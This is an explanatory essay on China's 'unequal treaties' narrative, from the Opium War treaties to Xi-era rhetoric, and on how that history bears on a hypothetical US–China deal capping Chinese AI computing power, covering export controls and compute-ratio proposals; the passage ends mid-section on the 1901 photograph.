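# The "unequal treaties" narrative in Chinese diplomacy and limits on Chinese AI computing power

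## The bargain in question: a cap on Chinese computing power in return for chips

"Unequal treaties" (*bupingdeng tiaoyue*) is the Chinese name for the agreements that foreign powers forced on China between 1842 and the 1940s, which placed most of the obligations on China. They were part of what Chinese leaders call the century of humiliation, the period from the First Opium War (1839–42) to 1949, when foreigners dominated the country. In the official account, the Communist Party ended that century, so a party leader who signed something resembling the old treaties would undo one of the party's proudest achievements.

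This history is relevant to a possible bargain over artificial intelligence, in which China would limit the computing power it uses for AI and let foreign inspectors into the country to check that it complied. In exchange, the United States would sell China better chips, but it would accept no limit of its own.

Beijing might object to such a deal in several ways that are easy to confuse. Officials might explicitly call it an unequal treaty. They might make a related charge, such as "containment" or "hegemony". Or they might reject it because the terms are poor, as any government would.

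### What compute is, and how well anyone can count it

In AI, "compute" means the computing power that developers use to train and run models. Most of it comes from specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia is the leading designer of these. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) defines a country's compute as its stock of AI processors, weighted by the effectiveness of each one. A country with many weak chips can therefore have less compute than a country with a few strong ones.

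Governments are interested in compute because it is the ingredient of AI they have the best chance of controlling. Ideas spread through papers, and anyone who has a trained model can copy it, but chips are physical objects. Few factories can make the good ones, customs officers can stop them at a border, and the quantities needed for advanced AI fill large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

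A compute cap is an agreed upper limit on computing power, which negotiators could set for a country's total stock, a single site, or a single training run (the long calculation that produces a model). The choice greatly affects verification, which is how each party checks that the other is complying. To check a limit on total stock, inspectors need to know about every chip in the country. A limit on sites lets them concentrate on the biggest data centres. To check a limit on training runs, they need to find the chips and also know what the chips are being used for.

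Analysts can estimate China's computing power, but only roughly. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, they have to estimate the chips already installed, the output of Chinese factories, legal imports, smuggling, and how long each kind of chip lasts. For factory output alone, the Trump administration estimated that Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, could make 200,000 of them in 2025, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put the figure at about 800,000. When serious estimates for one company differ by a factor of four, it's hard to see how the United States could rely on a cap without some kind of inspection.

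China's AI would also keep improving under a cap on compute, because better methods get more ability from the same hardware. *中国不能把自己的AI产业建成英伟达的海外客户* (roughly "China can't build its AI industry into an overseas customer of Nvidia"), a 2026 commentary from the Chinese outlet Huxiu, makes this point at length. Its examples are models that activate only some of their parts for each word, arithmetic at lower precision, and distillation, which transfers the abilities of a large model to a smaller one. The commentary concedes that clever algorithms can't replace chips, and that the most advanced training still needs a vast amount of compute. Progress under a cap would therefore probably be slower than if China had the extra chips.

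### US export controls in December 2026

For now, the United States limits Chinese computing power unilaterally, through export controls. Under these rules, a seller needs a government licence to supply China with advanced chips, chipmaking tools or remote compute.

The aim of the controls has changed more than once. Until 2022, according to Phillips-Robins and Tan, Washington mostly tried to stay one or two generations ahead in key technologies. The Biden administration dropped that goal. Its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said the country would "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in certain foundational technologies, including advanced chips, and officials set a performance threshold that they lowered over time. President Trump partly returned to the earlier approach. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China, and a January 2026 rule allowed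 Chinese customers to buy up to half as many H200s as Nvidia sells in the United States.

Nvidia has a newer generation of chips, but the H200 is still powerful. According to Phillips-Robins and Tan, it has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than the Huawei 910C, China's best chip when they wrote. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that the H200 remained the most advanced chip China could license, and that Chinese orders had been few.

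The latest change concerns chips that never enter China. Chinese companies had been renting time on Nvidia hardware owned by local firms in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, introduced a licence requirement for much of this trade in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster, anyone supplying advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China.

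BIS sets the threshold for "significant" at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores a little under 16,000, so about 760 of them reach the threshold, a tiny fraction of the two million or more that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered by the spring. BIS counts linked data centres together, so operators can't avoid the threshold by splitting the work between buildings. Operators already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. BIS also now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but excludes companies with American headquarters.

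The remote-access rule targets China, but it formally applies to every country under a US arms embargo, plus Macau. In its press release, BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to prevent evasion through data centres in third countries, and didn't name China. The commentary on Huxiu did name China, and observed that Washington now wants a say in who uses a chip as well as who buys it.

China has not signed on to any of these controls, which are American law about the sale and use of American technology. They place China under no obligation to Washington, and it may build as many of its own chips as it can. Under a negotiated cap, by contrast, China would consent to a limit on itself.

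### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI, and what they left out

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026, and AI was on the agenda at the last two meetings. In Washington in September, they set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", and describes both leaders as adopting it. The Chinese bulletin, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), also reports the dialogue and the channel but uses the ordinary term, "artificial intelligence".

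Neither the dialogue nor the incident channel limits anything. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House didn't define an incident. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, said publicly that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". The American side seemed more worried about limits. *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that Xi urged safeguards at the summit and Trump resisted curbs. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is discouraging for anyone who hopes for a cap that would bind both countries.

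The Shenzhen meeting of 19 November, held on the day the remote-access rule took effect, went slightly further. The two leaders agreed on what BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) calls "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump spoke the next day of "joint guardrails". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) compares this remark with China's own record of the meeting, which is short and adds little detail. Bessent gave the most specific result, saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that no major military operation should start without human involvement. As of late November, neither government had explained how this would work in practice, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

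*Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disagreements left for later meetings, the next of which should take place in Miami in December. The dialogue also includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

None of these accounts mentions a ceiling on compute for China or anyone else, and no official of either government appears to have proposed one as a term of agreement, so the bargain is hypothetical. It would also fit poorly with the language both governments now habitually use, because a cap on one country is hard to describe as reciprocal. The September fact sheet describes them as building a relationship on "respect, fairness, and reciprocity", and Bessent used similar words before Shenzhen.

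### Rationing exports to keep a fixed lead

The closest proposal to a China-only cap in current policy debate is to ration chip sales so that the United States keeps a chosen ratio of computing power over China. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate the American lead in total compute at roughly 10 to 1, and probably between 9 to 1 and 12 to 1. They consider the January rule too loose because selling China half as many H200s as the US market buys could mean as many as two million chips and a much smaller American lead.

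They would replace it with two limits. The United States would sell only chips that match the best ones China already makes in commercial quantities, so that Nvidia could compete with Huawei without Chinese developers automatically benefiting from American progress. Officials would also limit the quantity sold, aiming for a lead a bit below today's, perhaps 8 or 9 to 1. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House of Representatives' committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, wants a stricter rule that would allow exports only while American data-centre compute is at least ten times China's.

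If the United States has *U* units of compute, China has *D* units, and the target lead is *R* to 1, then the room for exports is *U*/*R* − *D*. With *U* at 100 and *D* at 10, a target of 8 to 1 leaves room for 2.5 units and a target of 10 to 1 leaves room for none. Moolenaar's threshold is hard to apply because it lies within the range of uncertainty about the real ratio. Trade can go ahead if the lead is 12 to 1 but stops if it's 9 to 1, and nobody can say with confidence which is true. He suggests that the intelligence agencies produce a yearly estimate. Phillips-Robins and Tan object that the agencies aren't set up for this sort of commercial analysis, and that one wrong number would misdirect a year of orders for chips that stay in use for several years.

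Unlike a compute cap, both schemes restrict what Americans sell and leave China free to build whatever it can at home, so the United States could adopt either one without China's agreement. If Huawei did so well that the ratio fell to 5 to 1, the United States would stop exporting, but China would not have broken any promise.

### The base deal

Suppose the two governments negotiated a cap, referred to below as the base deal. The numbers are invented, though the starting ratio matches the published estimate. The United States has 100 units of compute and China has 10. China promises never to exceed 15, counting chips from every source, including its own factories. The United States licenses enough chips to supply the extra 5, and China admits inspectors to check the total. The United States promises nothing about its own stock, which later grows to 300.

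| | At signing | Once the chips arrive | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| China under the base deal | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| American lead | 10 to 1 | 6.7 to 1 | 20 to 1 |
| China if the lead stayed at 10 to 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| China if the lead settled at 8 to 1 | 10 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

China benefits at first, as its compute rises by half and the American lead shrinks by a third. This relative gain disappears when the United States reaches 150 units, which restores the lead to 10 to 1. Any further American growth leaves China further behind than it was when it signed.

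The last two rows are more surprising. Moolenaar's rule sounds like the hard-line option, but it's compatible with China holding 30 units by the time the United States has 300, which is twice what the base deal permits, and it involves no Chinese signature and no inspectors. When the other side is growing quickly, a fixed number is much harsher than a fixed ratio. (The comparison flatters the ratio rules somewhat. China would still have to buy or make those 30 units, and Washington could tighten its rules at any time, whereas the base deal includes a promise of supply.)

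How much China would give up depends on what it could build alone. If its own factories would have brought it to only 12 units by the later date, a deal that caps it at 15 leaves it better off. If they would have brought it to 40, it has given up 25 units to get 5 early. Because estimates for Huawei are so uncertain, American negotiators would have trouble telling these cases apart, and Chinese negotiators would have good reason not to help them.

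So a Chinese official who had never heard of the Opium Wars might still refuse the base deal because of the numbers alone. The deal resembles the old treaties in other ways, since it binds only one country, puts foreign inspectors on Chinese soil, and has China agree in writing to stay behind. The terms above also do not specify how long the cap lasts, what happens if the inspectors find a sixteenth unit, or whether China can leave. Much of the resemblance to a nineteenth-century treaty would depend on how negotiators filled those gaps.

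## What makes a treaty unequal

Chinese scholars have never agreed on a list of the unequal treaties. Lam's *Unequal Treaties* (2023), a survey of how successive Chinese governments dealt with them, cites counts from 500 to 1,356. The grievance rests mainly on a handful of agreements that followed military defeats, and it is easiest to understand from their clauses.

### From Nanjing to Shimonoseki

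British and Chinese officials signed the Treaty of Nanjing aboard the British warship *Cornwallis* in August 1842, at the end of the First Opium War, which China lost. Under the articles in USC US-China Institute's *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842*, China opened five ports to British merchants, ceded the island of Hong Kong "in perpetuity", and agreed to pay Britain an indemnity of 21 million dollars: 6 million for opium that Chinese officials had confiscated, 3 million for debts that Chinese merchants owed to British ones, and 12 million for the cost of the British expedition. British troops would hold two islands until the money arrived and the ports opened. In return, Britain mostly agreed to stop fighting and let Chinese trade resume.

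Britain wanted an equality clause in the treaty because officials of the Qing dynasty, which ruled China until 1912, had made foreigners address them as petitioners. Article XI prescribed more dignified forms of address and put junior officials of the two countries "on a footing of perfect equality".

The Treaty of the Bogue, a supplement signed in 1843, and its attached trade regulations took away powers, including control of China's own tariffs, whose loss harmed the country for longer than the loss of money did. The two governments wrote the rates of duty into their agreements, so China could no longer change them without British consent. The usual rate settled at 5% of a cargo's value. In the 1870s Guo Songtao, China's first minister to Britain and France, complained that Western countries charged far more on imports, up to 100% on some goods, according to Dong Wang's *The Dissemination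 of International Law and the Study of the Unequal Treaties*. Fixed tariffs made it hard for China to raise revenue at the border or protect a new industry from foreign competition.

China also gave up the right to try foreigners. Under consular jurisdiction, or extraterritoriality, a British subject accused of a crime in China was tried by a British consul under British law. Wang gives an example from 1929, when the foreign-run police in Shanghai raided some gambling dens and arrested about 300 people. A Chinese court sentenced the Chinese defendants to 50 days in prison or fines of 200 to 450 dollars. The British court had to go back to a law from the reign of Henry VIII, and only bound the British gamblers to stay away from such places. The Spanish consul cautioned the Spaniards and let them go, since Spanish law apparently allowed the game. Two Russians, whose government had surrendered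 its consular rights in 1924, went before the Chinese court and got 50 days and a fine.

The supplement's most-favoured-nation clause entitled Britain to any privilege that China gave to another country. Such clauses are common and normally mutual, but China received no equivalent right. Other powers soon obtained the same promise from China, so a concession that one country won by force also went to countries that hadn't fought. China therefore couldn't placate one opponent with a new privilege without giving it to all of them.

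The Treaty of Tianjin (1858), which China signed after defeats in the Second Opium War, opened about ten more ports, let foreigners travel and preach inland, and allowed a permanent British minister in Beijing. The Qing court resisted carrying it out, so British and French troops occupied the capital in 1860 and forced the court to confirm the treaty, pay a larger indemnity, and cede more land beside Hong Kong.

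Japan, which China had regarded as a cultural inferior, then defeated China in a war over Korea. Under the Treaty of Shimonoseki (1895), China ceded Taiwan and the Penghu islands, gave up its claim to be Korea's overlord, and agreed to pay an indemnity of 200 million taels of silver. European governments concluded that China could refuse very little. Within three years Germany, Russia, France and Britain obtained leases on Chinese territory, three of them for 99 years.

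### The arms ban of 1901

In 1900 the Boxers, a movement hostile to foreigners and Christians, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing with the Qing court's support. Eight powers sent an army that took the city. China signed a settlement with eleven countries in September 1901. It contains the closest historical parallel to a limit on technology.

In Article V of the USC US-China Institute's *Boxer Protocol, 1901* (1901), China agreed to prohibit imports of arms and ammunition, and of "materials exclusively used for the manufacture of arms and ammunition", for two years. China might have to extend the ban for further two-year terms "in case of necessity recognized by the Powers", which left the foreign governments to decide when China could buy weapons again.

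The ban was part of a larger plan to keep the capital open to foreign troops. China agreed to demolish the Dagu forts, which guarded the river approach to Tianjin and Beijing, and any others that might block the way to the sea. Foreign soldiers would occupy twelve points along that route. The legations got a fortified quarter in Beijing where Chinese people could not live. Japan still had a garrison in the area under these provisions in July 1937, when its soldiers clashed with Chinese troops outside Beijing, starting a full-scale war.

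China also had to pay 450 million taels over 39 years, plus interest that would more than double the total. It pledged customs and salt revenues as security. It suspended official examinations for five years in cities where people had attacked foreigners. Only the French text was authoritative.

In August 1900, a year before the protocol, the British government forbade its own merchants to export arms to China. Like an American export control on chips, that order bound the seller and required no promise from Beijing. In Article V of the protocol, China itself agreed not to import arms, which is much closer to a negotiated cap on computing power.

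Neither worked well. The Powers had expected trouble. The Office of the Historian's *Index* to the American record of the talks lists a commission on enforcement and exchanges about how to define the banned materials. According to an August 1901 cable in Papers Past's *Trouble in China*, China's first draft of the required edict implied that arms could still be made in China. The British minister wanted to send the edict back. His colleagues overruled him, but they had those passages removed and told the Chinese envoys that the ban covered government purchases as well as private ones.

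By December, the Poverty Bay Herald (1901) was reporting that China had "eagerly opened her ports" to foreign munitions. The American president had no authority to stop the shipments, and the materials used to make rifles also had civilian uses, a problem that chip controls share. When officials in Canton asked for an exemption so that they could arm men against pirates, the foreign representatives refused, according to a British consular letter, *Enclosure to Despatch No. 63*. Smugglers were harder to deter, and in April 1903 *China* (1903), in the Star (Christchurch), reported that a German firm in Hong Kong was holding 40,000 Mauser rifles to sell when the ban expired in August. Russia wanted to renew the ban, but the other governments let it lapse because they thought it useless, according to a July cable in Papers Past, *China*. Britain repealed its own export ban on 10 August with *A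 Proclamation* (1903), published in The London Gazette.

Most of these reports are short press cables, but they consistently describe a restriction that humiliated China without doing much to disarm it. Article V was also narrower than the base deal, since it covered only imports and not production in Chinese arsenals.

### A phrase from the 1920s

Nobody called the Treaty of Nanjing unequal when it was signed in 1842. According to Lam, Qing officials at first tended to see such concessions as favours from the emperor to troublesome barbarians, and only later as losses of sovereignty. European jurists had long used "unequal treaty" as a technical term before it became a Chinese political slogan in the 1920s. By the middle of that decade, Wang finds, publishers had released more than a dozen books with *bupingdeng tiaoyue* ("unequal treaties") in the title. These sold alongside a wider literature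 of "national shame". One book on imperialism in China went through eleven printings between 1925 and 1930.

The Nationalists (Kuomintang) and the Communists, who would later fight for control of China, both adopted the phrase but defined it differently. In 1924 the Nationalists listed the terms that made a treaty unequal: leased territory, consular jurisdiction, foreign administration of the customs, and political rights that infringed Chinese sovereignty. The Communists also considered how a treaty came about. According to Lam, they considered a treaty unequal if one party used coercion and unjust methods to impose unequal obligations on the other.

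Chinese governments tried to revise the treaties before the slogan caught on. The republic that replaced the Qing in 1912 promised to honour them, hoping that compliance would win better terms. At the Paris Peace Conference of 1919, its delegates asked the Allies to end consular jurisdiction and return the German-held territory in Shandong province. The Allies refused the first request and gave Germany's rights in Shandong to Japan. Protests spread from Beijing, and the Chinese delegation declined to sign the Treaty of Versailles. At the Washington Conference of 1921–22, the powers offered a commission to decide whether Chinese courts had improved enough to try foreigners.

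The Soviet Union renounced most of the privileges that the tsars had acquired, although it kept a railway in Manchuria. The Nationalists concluded that pressure worked better than waiting. They backed a general strike and a blockade of Hong Kong in 1925–26, took over the British concession at Hankou, and by 1928 had recovered control of tariffs. In 1929 they declared an end to consular jurisdiction, but the largest powers ignored them. Britain and the United States gave it up in 1943, although Britain kept Hong Kong. They needed China as an ally against Japan, which had already embarrassed them by returning foreign concessions to the Chinese government it had set up in Nanjing.

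### Equal terms with Belgium

A treaty can remain quite unequal after its offensive wording is gone, as the dispute over China's 1865 treaty with Belgium shows. All Souls College's *Unshackled?* (2026), an essay by the historian Lucas Tse, explains that the treaty let Belgium revise China's tariffs whenever it chose, while China had no matching right. The government in Beijing terminated the treaty in November 1926, relying on *rebus sic stantibus*, the legal doctrine that a treaty lapses when the circumstances behind it have fundamentally changed.

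Belgium sued China at the Permanent Court of International Justice. This was awkward for the Chinese foreign minister, Wellington Koo, who had spent years arguing for such a court. His chief legal adviser, Wang Chonghui, was a deputy judge on it. They expected to lose, but they decided to appear because they thought defying the court would weaken the international law China was relying on. The court ordered temporary protection for Belgian interests in January 1927, but the two governments settled before it ruled on the case. No court has since decided whether China's unequal treaties were valid.

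The replacement, which Belgium signed with the Nationalist government in 1928, promised *parfaite égalité*, or perfect equality. In *Inequality and its Afterlives* (2026), the legal historian Lucas Brang writes that Belgium would surrender consular jurisdiction only as China opened its interior to foreign residents and capital. Liberal reformers defended this as a necessary evil, but the jurist Zhou Gengsheng argued that formal reciprocity hid a new kind of colonial control and that China had to protect its industries from foreign capital.

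Zhou's objection depends on the distinction between formal and substantive equality. A treaty is formally equal if it gives each party the same written obligations, and substantively equal if the burdens and benefits are comparable in practice. Suppose two countries let each other's companies build factories anywhere on their territory. If the first country has dozens of companies with money to invest abroad and the second has almost none, the rule is formally equal, but only the first can make much use of it.

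The Communists made a similar complaint about the Nationalists' 1946 commercial treaty with the United States, denouncing it as selling out the country even though its terms were largely reciprocal. Equal wording evidently didn't protect a treaty from attack when one economy was so much stronger. An agreement on compute could face the same attack. If Beijing and Washington both promised to freeze their stocks of computing power at today's level, the text would be symmetrical, but it would preserve an American lead of about ten to one.

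### Five marks of an unequal treaty

The clauses and the complaints against them suggest five features that identify an unequal treaty. This list is a working test based on the treaties and on writing about them, and no Chinese government has adopted it.

The Communist definition that Lam quotes lists *threat* first. British forces withdrew from Nanjing only after the emperor had accepted the terms and China had paid the first instalment.

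Zhang Tinghao, a writer of the 1920s, complained mainly about *one-way duties*. Wang quotes him as saying that the treaties gave imperialists rights to enjoy and gave China "obligations to be fulfilled". The one-sided most-favoured-nation clause fits that description.

The powers that foreign states exercised on Chinese soil included consular courts and the garrisons of 1901. Wang reports that Tseng Yu-hao, a judge who published a study of the treaties in 1931, connected them with a period when nobody seriously defended territorial sovereignty in Asia.

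*A fixed lower rank* is harder to find in a single treaty sentence, but a British agreement of 1902 comes close. Britain promised to give up consular jurisdiction once it was satisfied with the state of Chinese law, which left Britain to judge whether that law was good enough. Lam (2024), in *The Gentle Civilizer of the Far East*, dates this kind of subordination to the settlement of 1860, when the European powers placed China below themselves on a scale of civilisation.

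The Belgian treaty was unequal because it gave China *no free exit*. Tse's essay makes the broader point that every peaceful way of changing the treaties needed the consent of the countries that benefited from them. The renewal clause in the arms ban had the same defect.

The Treaty of Nerchinsk (1689), in which the Qing and Russian empires settled their border, is hard to classify. According to Lam, scholars generally regard it as an agreement between equals. Yet the Qing negotiators arrived with an army much larger than the Russian garrison, and Russia had to leave the Amur valley and demolish its fort at Albazin. The remaining terms were mostly mutual. Each empire would return the other's fugitives, and merchants with the right papers could trade across the border.

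| Mark | Nanjing and its supplement (1842–43) | Boxer Protocol (1901) | Nerchinsk (1689) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | Against China | Against China | Against Russia |
| One-way duties | Most of them, on China | Nearly all, on China | One main duty, on Russia, to give up Albazin |
| Foreign powers on Chinese soil | Hong Kong and consular courts | Garrisons and the legation quarter | None |
| Fixed lower rank | Not clearly | Yes | No |
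| No free exit | Yes | Yes | Permanent for both |

A threat and a demolished fort were not enough to give Nerchinsk a bad name. This may be because most of its terms ran both ways. It may also be because China was the stronger party. Lam favours the second explanation, arguing that the People's Republic applies the doctrine only to old treaties in which China saw itself as the weaker side. (Soviet historians, whose country had been on the other end, did later describe Nerchinsk as imposed by force.)

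Friendship between the parties also affects whether a treaty is called unequal. Between 1945 and 1955 the Soviet Union held a naval base at Port Arthur, in north-east China, which Roosevelt had secretly promised to Stalin without consulting the Chinese government. Lam observes that neither Moscow nor Beijing ever applied the doctrine to it, although foreign sailors on Chinese soil are a very clear mark of an unequal treaty. Beijing could therefore easily denounce a treaty with all five marks, but its decision whether to do so would still be partly political.

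### The legal position

Modern law on the subject comes mainly from the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. China joined in 1997. The United States signed but never ratified it, although American officials accept much of it as customary law. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a country obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the United Nations Charter. Article 51 covers coercion of individual negotiators.

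Economic pressure was more contentious. At the conference that drafted the convention, nineteen developing countries proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that almost any country that had accepted unfavourable terms could then try to escape them. The delegates compromised on a separate declaration, which condemned military, political and economic coercion in the making of treaties but did not change Article 52. A threat to withhold chips would therefore probably not void an agreement.

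Unequal terms are not a settled ground for invalidating a treaty either. Soviet Ukraine proposed to invalidate three kinds of treaty: aid agreements that really served to secure colonial rights, agreements giving foreign military bases almost unlimited privileges, and agreements that newly independent countries had to sign to gain independence. The other governments didn't adopt the proposal, and Lam points out that even it left out land taken in war, which was China's main grievance. The Soviet Union had inherited a good deal of such land from the tsars.

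The Chinese doctrine goes further, holding that unequal treaties never had legal force and that Hong Kong therefore remained Chinese territory throughout British rule. In 1972, soon after taking China's seat at the United Nations, the People's Republic persuaded the organisation to remove Hong Kong and Macau from its list of colonial territories. Had they stayed on the list, they might have been entitled to independence. Lam regards the removal as the only official practice that arguably supports the doctrine. China's own conduct was more flexible. In 1984 it agreed that Britain could run Hong Kong until 1 July 1997, when an 1898 lease on most of the colony's land expired, although there was no obvious reason to wait for the lease to end if it had been void.

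Lam interprets the doctrine as a historical story that supports China's territorial claims. He adds that China now acquires long leases itself, including a 99-year lease on the Sri Lankan port of Hambantota. The doctrine also raises a practical problem, because winners have dictated many peace treaties and colonial powers drew borders without asking the people who lived there. If unfairness made such agreements void, governments could challenge borders all over the world.

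That objection is weaker for an agreement about computing power, which would draw no borders. But a Chinese government that signed the base deal and later regretted it would still have little chance of getting out of it by calling it an unequal treaty. That charge would be mainly political, and the government would have to rely on whatever exit clause it had negotiated.

### How one-sided the system was

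Some historians think the familiar account portrays the Qing as too passive. Lam compares the Chinese text of the Treaty of Nanjing with the equally authoritative English text and finds that the Chinese version let the court interpret the war and the settlement in its own terms. Two views of the world coexisted uneasily until the invasion of 1860. On this reading, 1842 was a less decisive break than it is in the official chronology.

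*China in the age of unequal treaties* (2024) examines how far the treaties helped the Qing deter foreign aggression and preserve their sovereignty. They may have helped because a power with valuable trading rights throughout China had some reason to stop a rival from seizing the country. The Qing also refused some foreign demands, including Italy's in 1899 for a lease on Sanmen Bay. Eileen Scully, an American historian whose work Wang discusses, similarly describes consular jurisdiction as a contest in which Western governments, their unruly citizens, Chinese elites and opportunists all sought an advantage.

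These findings complicate the story of China as a helpless victim, but the terms were still unequal, because China couldn't set its own tariffs or try a foreigner for murder. Wang remarks that the Chinese jurists of the 1920s and 1930s had little interest in such subtleties. They wanted to know whether the treaties were legally valid.

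## How Chinese leaders and state media use the history

The Communist Party took credit for ending foreign domination before it formally founded the People's Republic. On 21 September 1949, Mao Zedong opened a conference of more than six hundred delegates with the address *The Chinese People Have Stood Up!* He promised, as quoted in Made in China Journal, that China would "no longer be a nation subject to insult and humiliation". Many accounts date these words to 1 October, when Mao proclaimed the new state at Tiananmen, but film of that ceremony shows him announcing the new government and reading out appointments, according to the web page *The Chinese people have stood up*.

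For the next forty years the party's version of history focused on how it had saved the country. According to *The National Humiliation Narrative* (Metcalf, 2020), after the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square in June 1989, officials gave more attention to what the West and Japan had done to China. They taught this history through "patriotic education", which starts in primary school and continues in party training and the media. The party's Central Committee issued the main guidelines in August 1994, and a law on patriotic education took effect in January 2024.

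Xi Jinping, the party's leader since 2012, presents the same history as the first half of a recovery and calls the second half the "great rejuvenation" of the Chinese nation. In his speech for the party's centenary on 1 July 2021, he used the treaty phrase literally, crediting the revolution with ending "all the unequal treaties" that foreign powers had imposed. Later in the speech he used more general language about the present, warning that China would never let any foreign force "bully, oppress, or subjugate" it.

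Metcalf argues that this history also constrains the party. People accept its rule on the understanding that it will look after China, so they expect a response when foreigners slight the country. In October 2019 the general manager of the Houston Rockets, an American basketball team, posted a message supporting protesters in Hong Kong. He soon deleted it, but the Chinese broadcaster still dropped the team's games. Metcalf thinks the party would have lost credibility at home if it had done nothing.

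He also notes that Chinese internet users sometimes get to see and denounce foreign posts that the censors have blocked. This complicates any claim about audience costs, the political damage that leaders suffer at home for backing down, because officials have some control over how much anger there is, even if the anger is real.

### Denying a foreign claim

Chinese diplomats have used the phrase "unequal treaties" to deny that a foreign government had any right to Chinese territory. On 8 March 1972, China's representative at the United Nations wrote to the chairman of its decolonisation committee about Hong Kong and Macau. He described both as questions resulting from a "series of unequal treaties" that imperialists had imposed on China (United Nations, *Letter dated 8 March 1972 from the Permanent Representative of China*, 1972). In the fuller text, he asked for the two territories to be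 taken off the list of colonies (*Letter from the Chinese Permanent Representative to the United Nations*, 1972).

In that letter, the phrase supported China's legal claim that Britain and Portugal were merely occupying its territory. This argument built on earlier work by Chinese jurists. *Locating TWAIL Scholarship in China* (Yilin Wang, 2022) describes a generation of international lawyers who made the treaties one of their main subjects. One of them, Wang Tieya, was still arguing in 1990 that Western powers had used international law in China mainly to enforce the unequal treaties. Yilin Wang finds that mainstream Chinese international lawyers are now more pragmatic and treat the law as a tool that China can use too.

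Beijing also called the nineteenth-century treaties that gave Russia large areas north of the Amur river and east of the Ussuri unequal. It did so most forcefully in the 1960s, when relations with Moscow collapsed and the two armies fought on the border. China nevertheless settled that border in agreements between 1991 and 2004, which left nearly all the land with Russia. So Chinese leaders can call a treaty unequal for years and still accept most of its results once they want better relations with the other country.

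A cap on computing power would not involve any old claim for Beijing to deny, so this use of the phrase has little bearing on negotiations over the base deal.

### Deng Xiaoping and Li Hongzhang

The Qing statesman Li Hongzhang signed the Treaty of Shimonoseki in 1895 and the Boxer Protocol in 1901. His name became shorthand for an official who signs away the country. Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, used the name when he met the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, in Beijing on 24 September 1982.

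Thatcher hoped to trade British sovereignty over Hong Kong for the right to keep administering it. Premier Zhao Ziyang had already told her that China would not let others run the territory on its behalf, according to the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Release of MT's private files for 1982*. In the Chinese text, *Our Basic Position On the Question of Hong Kong* (1982), Deng explained that he couldn't give way because China's present leaders would be "just like Li Hongzhang" if China failed to recover Hong Kong in 1997. He said the people would then have no reason to trust them, and any Chinese government would have to "voluntarily leave the political stage".

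People often remember Deng's 1982 remarks to Thatcher as a vow not to be another Li Hongzhang. He reportedly came closer to those words in 1983, when he told delegates from Hong Kong and Macau that he would look like another Li if he extended Britain's lease. Although Thatcher was relying on three treaties that Deng regarded as worthless, the 1982 text doesn't contain the phrase "unequal treaty". Deng talked about what would happen to a Chinese leader who gave in.

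Negotiators have good reason to make such claims whether or not they're true. If Thatcher believed that a concession would bring down the Chinese government, she had less reason to keep asking for one. Deng was in a very strong position at home, and nobody can test his claim that he would have had to resign. His statement is good evidence that Chinese leaders find the comparison useful in negotiations, but weaker evidence that the public would have removed them.

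Deng was also flexible about almost everything except sovereignty. He told Thatcher that Hong Kong could remain capitalist and keep most of its laws, and he was prepared to wait fifteen years to recover it. In 1983 he suggested starting the talks with arrangements for the period after 1997 and returning to sovereignty later, which would let the British retreat gracefully. A Chinese leader in talks about computing power might similarly refuse one term absolutely, such as a permanent ceiling on China alone, and bargain over the rest.

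Eleven years later, while quarrelling with Britain over constitutional changes in Hong Kong, the Chinese government made this private warning public. On the anniversary of the meeting, Xinhua, the state news agency, released the full text of Deng's remarks. The South China Morning Post's *China uses Deng's old speech as a warning* (1993) drew attention to a different passage, in which Deng had threatened to take the territory back before 1997 if there were serious disturbances. *People's Daily*, the party's main newspaper, gave the text half of its front page. The British embassy reported in a telegram, *Hong Kong* (1993), that the newspaper offered no explanation.

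### The 1901 photograph

In March 2021 senior American and Chinese diplomats met in Anchorage, Alaska, and argued in front of the cameras. Yang Jiechi, China's top diplomat, told the Americans that they had no standing to address China "from a position of strength". *People's Daily* then posted two photographs on Weibo, a Chinese social media platform, one of the Anchorage meeting and one of the signing of the Boxer Protocol in 1901.

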